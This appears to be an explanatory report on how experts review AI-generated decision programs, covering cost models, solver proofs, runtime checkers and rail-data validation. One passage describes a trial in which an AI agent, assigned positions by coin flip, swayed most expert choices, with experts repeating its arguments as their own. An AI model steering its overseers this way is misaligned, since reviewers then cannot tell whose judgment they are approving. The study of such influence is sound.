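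The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) gives the example of measuring the crop per hectare or per dollar spent. Another choice was whether to adjust for differences between the farms that took part and those that did not, or to compare how much each group changed over time. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the AI agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants did not know about the coin flip.

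They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An expert who ignored the agent would match the coin half the time, so the result means that the coin settled far more than a third of the choices. If a share d of choices simply went the agent's way and the experts made the rest independently, then

0.86 = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 0.72

Under this simple model, the coin determined 72% of the choices. Even experts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them.

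The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance in a group of 50. But the recommendation depends on an estimate, which the four earlier choices affect. The team could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which options the agent had favoured on those four choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They did not plan this analysis in advance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the main effect is much too large for the late registration to explain.

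The trial measures deference, not missed errors. Both options were defensible, so an expert who accepted the agent's choice did nothing wrong and may have saved time. The agent also had instructions to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Experts might resist more if an agent argued for a real mistake.

The explanations participants gave afterwards are more worrying for anyone who relies on expert review. Participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and over half thought they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. If a doctor signs a statement explaining why they approved a rule, the reasoning may therefore be the model's. The statement would be better evidence if the doctor had written down the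 rule they expected before seeing the model's version, or had not helped develop the program.

One of the four choices was what to measure, which can matter more than anything else in a program. Zhang and Coston point out that 92% of the experts picked the outcome measure their agent favoured. The hospital software that gave less help to Black patients went wrong at this step, when its developers chose to predict costs. An agent could have made an honest case for cost as a convenient measure of need, because the data are complete and cost is linked to illness.

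A reviewer who reads only the finished analysis may not notice that the analyst had a choice. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse a dataset on immigration that 42 human teams had already studied. The agents reached opposing conclusions, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Passing review is weak evidence for a conclusion when the opposite conclusion would have passed too. The experts may not have missed errors, though, since two careful analyses can disagree.

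Readable code helps only partly with this, because it shows which option the model chose but usually not the alternatives. For example, the potassium rule in the hypertension program doesn't show that it could have used laboratory results.

### The missing experiment

The argument for generated programs depends on subject experts finding the wrong rules in real code. None of the studies described here directly measures whether they do.

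| Study | Who reviewed | What they saw | Known flaws | Counted how many people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | Marketing and sales professionals | Explanations in prose | Yes | Yes |
| Srinivasan and Menzies | Specialists | Rules in prose | No | No |
| Khojah and colleagues | Programmers | Python | Yes | No |
| O'Brien | Scientists | Their own generated code | No | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh | Laypeople | A model and its predictions | Yes | Yes |
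| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Statistical analysts | An AI agent's work and advice | No, both options were defensible | No |

Yan and colleagues came closest to testing whether experts find the errors, because they had two experts rate generated database queries and look for mistakes. But the errors arose naturally rather than being planted, so nobody knows how many the experts overlooked.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a short program that a panel of doctors had already agreed on and plant several errors in it, such as a wrong threshold, a reversed sign and a missing group of patients. Some doctors would read the code, others would read a prose description, and a third group would use a tool to test a black box with the same behaviour. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether reading code finds errors that testing misses, which is the argument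 for readable code. Each group could include pairs of a doctor and a programmer, to see whether two people with one skill each do as well as one person with both.

The test could give a useful answer with few participants. If 30 doctors each read a program with four planted errors and found 60% of the errors overall, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, or somewhat more if some doctors were much better than others. Comparing the groups would take more people.

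The researchers would also have to count how often doctors object to correct rules. Suppose a program has 20 rules, two of which are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong rules and objects to 10% of the correct ones will, on average, catch 1.4 errors and raise 1.8 false objections. If the hospital changes every rule the reviewer objects to, it will, on average, change more correct rules than wrong ones. A reviewer who catches the same share of wrong rules but objects to only 2% of the correct ones would raise about one false objection in every three programs.

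## How much expert time does review take, and what can be automated?

Experts can review a program's rules before anyone uses it, or check each decision afterwards. Reading the rules takes the same time whether the program decides ten cases or ten thousand, but the total time needed to check decisions grows with the number of cases. Software can also do part of the review before an expert starts.

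### Reading rules or checking cases

As an illustration, suppose that a program has 30 rules and that two experts each spend ten minutes on every rule. The review takes 30 × 2 × 10 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours. If the program then decides 4,500 cases and an expert spends two minutes checking each one, the checks take 150 hours. The two methods cost the same when

cases = (rules × reviewers × minutes per rule × number of reviews) / minutes per case

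With one review, the break-even is 600 / 2 = 300 cases. If the experts later review all the rules four more times, they spend 50 hours in total and the break-even rises to 1,500 cases.

The figure of ten minutes per rule is a guess, because measurements of rule review are scarce. The closest one is for lists of medical codes, which computable phenotypes use to recognise a condition. *An automation framework for clinical codelist development validated with UK data* (Aslam, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians took 7 to 9 hours to review lists containing about 14,000 codes. Software had already accepted more than 80% of the codes because they also appeared in a trusted library. That left fewer than 2,800, so the clinicians spent an average of at least nine seconds on each. Deciding whether a code belongs under "asthma" is much easier than judging a threshold or a weight, so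 a rule should take far longer.

Published review times per case vary widely. Experts took about half a minute per alert in *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring*. In *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system* (Wolfensberger, Faes Hesse and colleagues, 2026), Swiss teams needed an average of 13.5 minutes to decide whether a patient had caught pneumonia in hospital, while an experienced team in Zurich had needed four. Analysts took 20 to 30 minutes per patient in *An electronic health record (EHR) phenotype algorithm to identify patients*, a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The table holds the rule review at ten hours and varies only the time per case.

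| Case | Time per case | Break-even, one rule review | Break-even, five rule reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert from home monitoring | 30 seconds | 1,200 cases | 6,000 cases |
| Illustration above | 2 minutes | 300 | 1,500 |
| Hospital pneumonia, experienced team | 4 minutes | 150 | 750 |
| Hospital pneumonia, new teams | 13.5 minutes | 44 | 222 |
| ADHD | 20 to 30 minutes | 20 to 30 | 100 to 150 |

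Except for the alerts, the measured times show how long it takes to work out the right answer from a patient's record. A doctor who only glanced at the program's answer would be faster but would probably miss more. Better tools can also speed up case review. In an eight-case trial, staff time fell from 31.1 to 10.5 minutes per case with *Pheno+*, software that helps doctors list a patient's symptoms for genetic diagnosis.

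### What the comparison leaves out

The largest omission may be the time spent connecting a program to a hospital's data. The Swiss hospitals received a finished Python program that selects patients for review using up to five indicators, such as chest scans and body temperature. They still spent 55 to 437 hours setting it up, or 198 on average. Adding 198 hours to the ten-hour review would raise the break-even from 300 cases to 6,240 at two minutes each. Most of that setup would also be necessary for a black-box model, so it is part of automating the task and is weak evidence about readable code.

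Testing needs labelled cases, for which someone has already established the right answer. At 20 to 30 minutes per record, labelling 300 test patients would take 100 to 150 hours, at least ten times as long as the rule review. Someone also has to choose the cases and design the tests. *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* points out that the labels are imperfect, because reviewers differ in training and records contain conflicting information.

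But skipping these tests would be risky. When the Swiss teams compared the program's selections with patients they had reviewed by hand, every hospital had to check its input data again. A common fault was that the data left out certain types of chest scan. The program's rules were fine, so reading them would not have revealed the gap.

Settling disagreements between reviewers also takes expert time. In the code-list project, two clinicians judged each borderline code, and a third decided when they disagreed. If two experts disagreed about three of the 30 rules in the illustration, and spent 20 minutes with a third person settling each one, the review would take three more hours of the three people's combined time.

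Checking cases and reviewing rules also catch different errors. A doctor who checks a case may notice that a blood pressure of 510/85 must be a typing mistake, which no review of the rules can reveal. But a doctor who checks cases one at a time may correct hundreds of decisions without realising that the same wrong rule caused them all.

A hospital could also check a random sample of decisions. Checking 300 cases at two minutes each takes ten hours, the same as the rule review. If 5% of the sampled decisions are wrong, the hospital knows the program's error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Sampling is a good way to measure how often a program fails, but an expert may still have to read the rules to find out why.

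### Reviewing the rules again

*How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* explains that clinical rules need maintenance because medical evidence and the record systems that supply the data both change. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* proposes updating rules for chronic lung disease every one or two years and repeating the validation after each major update. On that schedule, the four extra reviews in the illustration would cover four to eight years.

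Physician's Weekly reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 alerts in use before it ran two three-month rounds of review. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every alert, reading them all once would take a combined total of about 140 hours.

A hospital can reduce review time by rereading only the rules that changed. If each of the four updates changes three rules, each extra review takes one hour, and the total is 14 hours instead of 50. The break-even then falls from 1,500 cases to 420. Skipping the unchanged rules is safe only if the changes do not alter their effect, and software can check much of that.

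### What software can check first

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model, almost always Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Python programs to control a simulated steel mill. The mill rolls a hot slab several times until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The team then ran an automatic audit on 174 of these programs, which took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. For the best program, the audit made 65 checks:

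| Kind of check | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the code | 29 | Look for forbidden commands and divisions by a number that could be zero |
| Ranges of values | 9 | If the slab is 5 to 110 mm thick and the target is 5 to 15 mm, the difference must lie between −10 and 105 mm |
| Proofs | 10 | Try to prove that the program never rolls a slab thinner than its target |
| Tests on 207 inputs | 17 | Run the program on a slab that is only 0.1 mm too thick |

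The proofs and tests use 11 domain specifications, which are statements about steel rolling that a good program should satisfy. For example, a higher rolling force should never lead to a higher speed. The audit proved that all 174 programs satisfy the three most important safety specifications. It also showed that 92 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs.

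The audit raised only warnings, no errors, and the number of warnings was a poor guide to quality. Better programs had slightly more warnings (a correlation of 0.16) because they were longer and had more code for the structural checks to flag. In the run that produced the best program, though, that program had three warnings and a very poor one had seven. A hospital that rejected programs with many warnings might discard good ones.

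The best program passed every safety check but failed on 5 of 42 jobs outside the range it was developed on. In one of them, the slab had reached 5.400015 mm and the target was 2 mm, so it had to be reduced by another 3.400015 mm. The program has a rule for finishing the job in one pass, but it applies only if the remaining reduction is within the maximum allowed, 3.4 mm, and here it was 0.000015 mm over. Another rule then requested a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until the job ran out of passes.

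None of the 11 specifications required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues point out that one more line would have exposed the fault by requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass. An automatic check covers only what someone has specified, so an expert has to approve the list of specifications and look for missing ones. This can still save a lot of time. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on each specification, all 11 take less than four hours of expert time, and the team could apply them to all 174 programs.

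The audit software also contained mistakes, and the team fixed five before publishing the results. One had made 11 sound programs appear to break the safety rules. Another was more dangerous because it produced false proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The best program actually removes 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab under the same conditions.

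### How a solver proves a property

A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. To check whether a property of some code always holds, a tester gives the solver the code's rules and the opposite of the property. Any values that satisfy both are a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every possible input.

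*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) applies this to a guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors should treat a patient urgently if a sustained reading is at least 160 systolic or at least 110 diastolic. The study tested a version of the rule with "and" where the guideline has "or". With Z3, the solver the study used, the check could look like this:

```python
from z3 import *

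systolic, diastolic = Ints("systolic diastolic")
program_treats = And(systolic >= 160, diastolic >= 110)   # should be Or
guideline_treats = Or(systolic >= 160, diastolic >= 110)

solver = Solver()
solver.add(guideline_treats, Not(program_treats))
print(solver.check())
```

The last two conditions describe a patient who qualifies for treatment under the guideline but not under the program. Z3 returns "sat", meaning such a patient exists, and can produce an example, such as a reading of 160/80. Changing `And` to `Or` makes the two conditions contradict each other, so Z3 returns "unsat", which proves the property.

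The study ran the same kind of check on 832 invented sets of clinical rules, 612 of which violated a stated safety property. It compared the solver with three other ways of finding the violations.

| Method | Violations found | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 of 612 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 reading the rules | 612 of 612 | 5.9 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 of 612 | 0.004 seconds |
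| Three physicians, majority vote | 16 of 20 | not reported |

The random tests missed violations that occur only when many conditions coincide. For example, if a fault needs six conditions and each holds independently for a quarter of random inputs, only one input in 4,096 triggers the fault on average. A thousand random tests would miss it about 78% of the time.

The physicians saw fewer rule sets, 30 in all, and had trouble with the same kind of fault. They found every violation that depended on up to three conditions or visits, three of the four that depended on four conditions or visits, and one of the four that depended on six. There were very few cases, but the results suggest that experts can check simple rules more reliably than rules that interact.

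GPT-5.5 did as well as the solver, so a hospital that only wants to find faults could use either. But when a solver reports no violation, it has proved there is none, while a language model's report is a judgement that has been right so far. Exact proofs about large neural networks take too much computation for solvers to replace testing. Being able to prove things about a short program is therefore an advantage over a black box, and it doesn't depend on how well people read code.

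The proof is only as reliable as the property and the translation of the rules into logic. During the study, the team found that its software had briefly reported a timed-out check as a proof of safety. If the expert who wrote the property had also confused "and" with "or", the faulty rule would have passed the solver's check.

### Rail signalling: the model proposes, the solver decides

Train control in Europe uses a similar division of labour for a different task, checking data. Trains that use the European Train Control System read data such as speed limits from devices on the track called balises. Wrong data can be dangerous. In 2019, a French high-speed train under this system crossed a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100, and investigators recommended using formal proof tools when evaluating how such data are validated.

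Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe a system at CLEARSY, a French company that specialises in safety-critical software. Claude reads the official specifications and drafts rules in a mathematical notation. A solver then checks the track data against each rule, and engineers review both the drafts and the results. One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 m apart if they are on the same stretch of track. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

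```python
for a, b in combinations(balises, 2):
    if a.group == b.group and a.track == b.track:
        assert abs(a.position - b.position) >= 500   # hundredths of a metre
```

The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so 5 m becomes 500. Some early drafts of the distance rules left out this conversion. With 5 instead of 500, the rule would accept balises 10 cm apart, and the solver would correctly report that the data satisfied it. A reviewer who knows the railway requirement and the solver's units can spot the mistake at once.

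In a test on track data with planted errors, the solver ran 42 rules in about five minutes. The data satisfied 28 rules and violated seven, and each violation matched a planted error. The other seven rules had nothing to check, for instance because the track had no equipment of the relevant type. The solver reports these separately, so readers are less likely to mistake them for rules that passed. Lecomte and Germain do not give the total number of planted errors, so the share that the rules caught is unknown.

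The system now has 82 rules, 22 from the official specifications and 60 from the company's engineering practice. The team counted 147 rules in the specifications, but only 43 of them can be checked from the track data the system uses. The solver can only find violations of rules that someone has written into the system, so engineers can use these counts to see how much of the specifications they still have to check in other ways.

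CLEARSY requires someone other than the author to review each rule. The reviewer compares the rule with the clause it came from and rejects it if it covers more or less than the clause does. Lecomte and Germain plan to publish how long each rule takes to review and how many drafts the reviewers reject. Those figures would replace the main guess in the cost model, at least for railway engineers.

### Checks that run alongside the program

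The amiodarone reminder in Boston stopped working after its approval, when a drug code changed. A runtime checker is meant to catch such failures by running alongside a program and raising an alarm if the program's behaviour breaks a rule. Programmers rarely write these checkers because they take a lot of work, so *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them from a program's existing tests.

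One test adds an item to a list, removes it and checks that the list is empty. A faulty program that always returns an empty list would pass. The checker generated from this test keeps its own record of every item added or removed and compares that record with the list after each change, so it detects the fault as soon as someone adds an item.

FlyCatcher automatically validates each checker before anyone uses it. It first confirms that the code is valid, contains at least one check and refers to functions that exist. It then runs the checker during other tests of the same program, where it should not raise an alarm. If a step fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, produced valid checkers for 48 of 400 tests without this feedback and for 334 with it. Of these 334, 300 passed a final run on each program's full set of tests.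 A checker typically took 15 seconds to generate and cost an average of $0.60 per test.

To test whether the checkers find faults, Souza and colleagues made small changes to one of the programs. The checkers caught only 26 (1.4%) of the 1,822 changed versions that passed the original tests, but many of the changes were harmless. Of 30 missed versions the team examined, 18 produced the same results as the original program, and in the other 12 the tests never triggered the fault.

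The existing tests serve as the specification, so the checkers repeat the tests' mistakes. If a test for the Boston reminder used the old drug code, a checker based on it would probably look for the old code too, and would not have raised an alarm when the code changed. The validation also rejects any checker that raises an alarm during the existing tests, even if the checker is right and the program is wrong. An expert would need to look at some of the rejected checkers to find such cases.

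### Does decision code need to stay readable?

If software does more of the checking, people may have less reason to read code. MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Nir Shavit, predicts that readable code will disappear. Language models write tidy code today because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess programs also began by imitating people, but after playing millions of games against themselves they found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects AI-written code to develop in the same way. People could still test how such a program behaves, but examining its code would take a lot of work, and it is unclear how much they would learn. Trusted AI tools would establish that a program is correct, and the AI that wrote it could analyse or change it on request.

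Huntley (2026), a software engineer, makes a more moderate claim in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*. Huntley presents a deliberately confusing Haskell function and suggests asking a language model to explain it in simple Python. The explanation is that the function reverses a word and then sorts its letters alphabetically, which anyone can follow even if they could never have read the original.

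The explanation describes the function correctly, but the Python version has a misleading variable name: `moved` is true when no letters have moved. The code still works because the rest of it treats "true" as "finished". But a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand that step, and could discover the mistake only by reading the code. An explanation of a program that makes decisions about patients could be misleading in the same way, so someone has to compare it with the program or test it.

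Some evidence supports Shavit. GPT-5.5 found every violation in the clinical rule sets, and GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws in the stroke models without looking inside them. This kind of checking is enough for a function that sorts letters, because everyone agrees on the correct result.

People disagree about what many decision programs should do. Whether low potassium should lower a patient's priority for a hormone test depends on what the hospital wants from the program, and an AI tool can check the answer only after someone has decided it. Writing that decision down often produces the rule. The specification for the blood pressure rule above is "treat if the first number is at least 160 or the second at least 110", which is as long as the code. If experts have to read and approve that sentence anyway, making the code unreadable saves them no time.

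The argument for readable code is weaker for the steel mill, because 11 short specifications cover much of what matters and engineers can measure the result in a simulator. They could reasonably use a program nobody had read in full if they added the missing requirement about progress.

When experts need to read the rules, the number of rules matters a lot because rules can affect one another. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and 30 rules form 435. If each rule depends on one yes-or-no condition, ten rules can divide patients into at most 1,024 groups, which a program can list for a doctor to sort through. Thirty rules could produce more than a billion groups. A solver can still check whether a program with 30 rules satisfies a stated property, but nobody can look through the results for that many groups to find something unexpected.

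A program with fewer rules is sometimes less accurate. A hospital can measure the difference by testing a short program and a longer one on the same patients. It can also keep only the code that makes the decision short. The software that fetches records, converts units and displays results could run to thousands of lines that no doctor reads, because programmers can test whether it handles weights and dates correctly.
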